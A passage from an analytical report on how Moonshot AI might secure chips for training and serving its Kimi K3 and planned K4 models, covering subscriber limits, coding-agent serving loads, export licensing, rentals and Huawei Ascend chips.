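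They suspect that K4 will replace this method. According to them, a prominent Moonshot researcher said the team had found nothing better and did not want to change too many things at once, so it kept the method in K3. Moonshot would have to test alternatives at several sizes before relying on one in a large run, and could do many of these tests on modest groups of chips.

#### Customers

Moonshot's July notice is the best evidence that it needs chips for customers, and the shortage seems to have lasted into the autumn. 01Founder (2026), in *KIMI之殇*, reports that K3.1 Pro users on a 199-yuan monthly plan complained that a few complex tasks nearly used up their limits. One developer sent 49 requests through two accounts and calculated that the old version of a 699-yuan plan had allowed 1.94 times as much use as the new one. The test was small, and other users' limits may have changed by different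 amounts.

At the same time, Moonshot cut its prices for developers who pay by the token. A million output tokens cost 68 yuan with K3.1 Pro, down from 100 with K3. Moonshot may have found more chips, learned to serve the model more cheaply, or moved capacity from subscribers to developers. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026) argues that Moonshot was already giving priority to business customers in July because heavy subscribers can cost more to serve than they pay.

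Programming agents put an unusually heavy load on the chips. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on K3. In the median session, the agent called the model 65 times. The median call had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. On a server with eight B300s, K3 left room for only 3.25 million tokens of stored text. When more than eight sessions ran at once, the server started discarding text that later calls would soon reuse, and then had to reprocess it.

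If all 32 servers in Qingyang were limited to eight sessions each, they could handle only 256 sessions at once, or one per chip. Moonshot can probably handle more with larger groups of linked chips and its own software, but a few hundred Blackwells would still do little to relieve the shortage.

K4 would make this problem worse. K3 fits on one B300 server but not on a server with eight B200s. A model twice as large would need about 2.8 terabytes for its parameters at half a byte each, more than the roughly 2.2 terabytes of memory in a B300 server. Moonshot would have to link several servers or use racks of 72 GPUs. It might therefore want Blackwells to serve K4 even if it trained the model on Hoppers.

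#### Why the search does not reveal K4's size

An outsider could not tell from an order for more chips what Moonshot planned to do with them. If Moonshot obtained 8,000 GB300s, it could use them to pre-train a model with nearly three times K3's compute in 90 days. It could also pre-train another model of K3's size in a month and spend the other two months on reinforcement learning. Or it could serve customers on the new chips and pre-train K4 on Alibaba's Hoppers.

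The number of chips would only set an upper limit on the size of the pre-training run, and that limit would depend on how long Moonshot was willing to wait. A contract for tens of thousands of linked chips at one site would be much stronger evidence of a large run than many small rentals would be. Frequent updates such as K3.1 would suggest that more of the compute is going into reinforcement learning.

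### Where more chips could come from

Renting abroad has become much harder since the search began. The November rule's licensing threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies is equivalent to about 330 B200s. A cluster of that size would take more than two years to pre-train K3 on 30 trillion tokens at 35 per cent utilisation. Moonshot could not avoid the rule by renting from European companies, which it also covers. Small rentals could still help with experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

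Licensed H200s are a better option for pre-training. If the Alibaba cluster's existing chips are full-speed Hoppers, adding 50,000 H200s would allow a training run ten times as large in about three months. Those 50,000 chips are roughly 5 per cent of the number US policy could allow Chinese companies to buy. But Beijing restricts these imports too, and there is no public evidence that Moonshot has sought a licence. The reports also say Moonshot wants Blackwells, not H200s.

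Alibaba could provide Moonshot with more Hoppers from its existing stock, but it would have to take them from its own Qwen models or other customers. The US has also blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, which makes it harder for Alibaba to expand abroad. China Mobile could be another source, because it invested in Moonshot and runs large data centres, though it is not known to rent chips to Moonshot.

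Moonshot could reduce its need for chips by letting other companies serve more of its customers. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was discussing deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi and share the revenue. Their chips would not train K4, but Moonshot would earn money from customers it cannot serve itself and could keep more of its Hoppers for research.

#### Chinese chips

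Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend platform supported K3 from the day Moonshot released the weights. Customers with Ascend chips could therefore run the finished model, but this does not show that Moonshot used Ascends to train K3, and Moonshot has not said that it did.

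Training on Ascends would be a much bigger step, because the software would also have to update the parameters and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Moonshot wrote MoonEP and FlashKDA for Nvidia chips, so it would have to adapt or replace much of its training software.

Huawei's Ascend chips are also in short supply. 01Founder says DeepSeek reportedly plans to deploy at least 160,000, but manufacturing, high-speed memory and packaging limit production. If DeepSeek gets that many, Chinese companies will have access to domestic chips on a scale that could matter for K4, but DeepSeek will also be competing with Moonshot for Huawei's output. According to 虎嗅网, demand for AI computing power in China grew by 417 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew by 128 per cent. If the two were equal at the start of that year, demand was more than twice supply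 by the end.

Moonshot's most practical use of Ascends would probably be to serve customers. Since the chips can already run K3, this would take much less new software than training on them. Moonshot could then use more of its Hoppers to train K4, even if it never found the Blackwells it was looking for.
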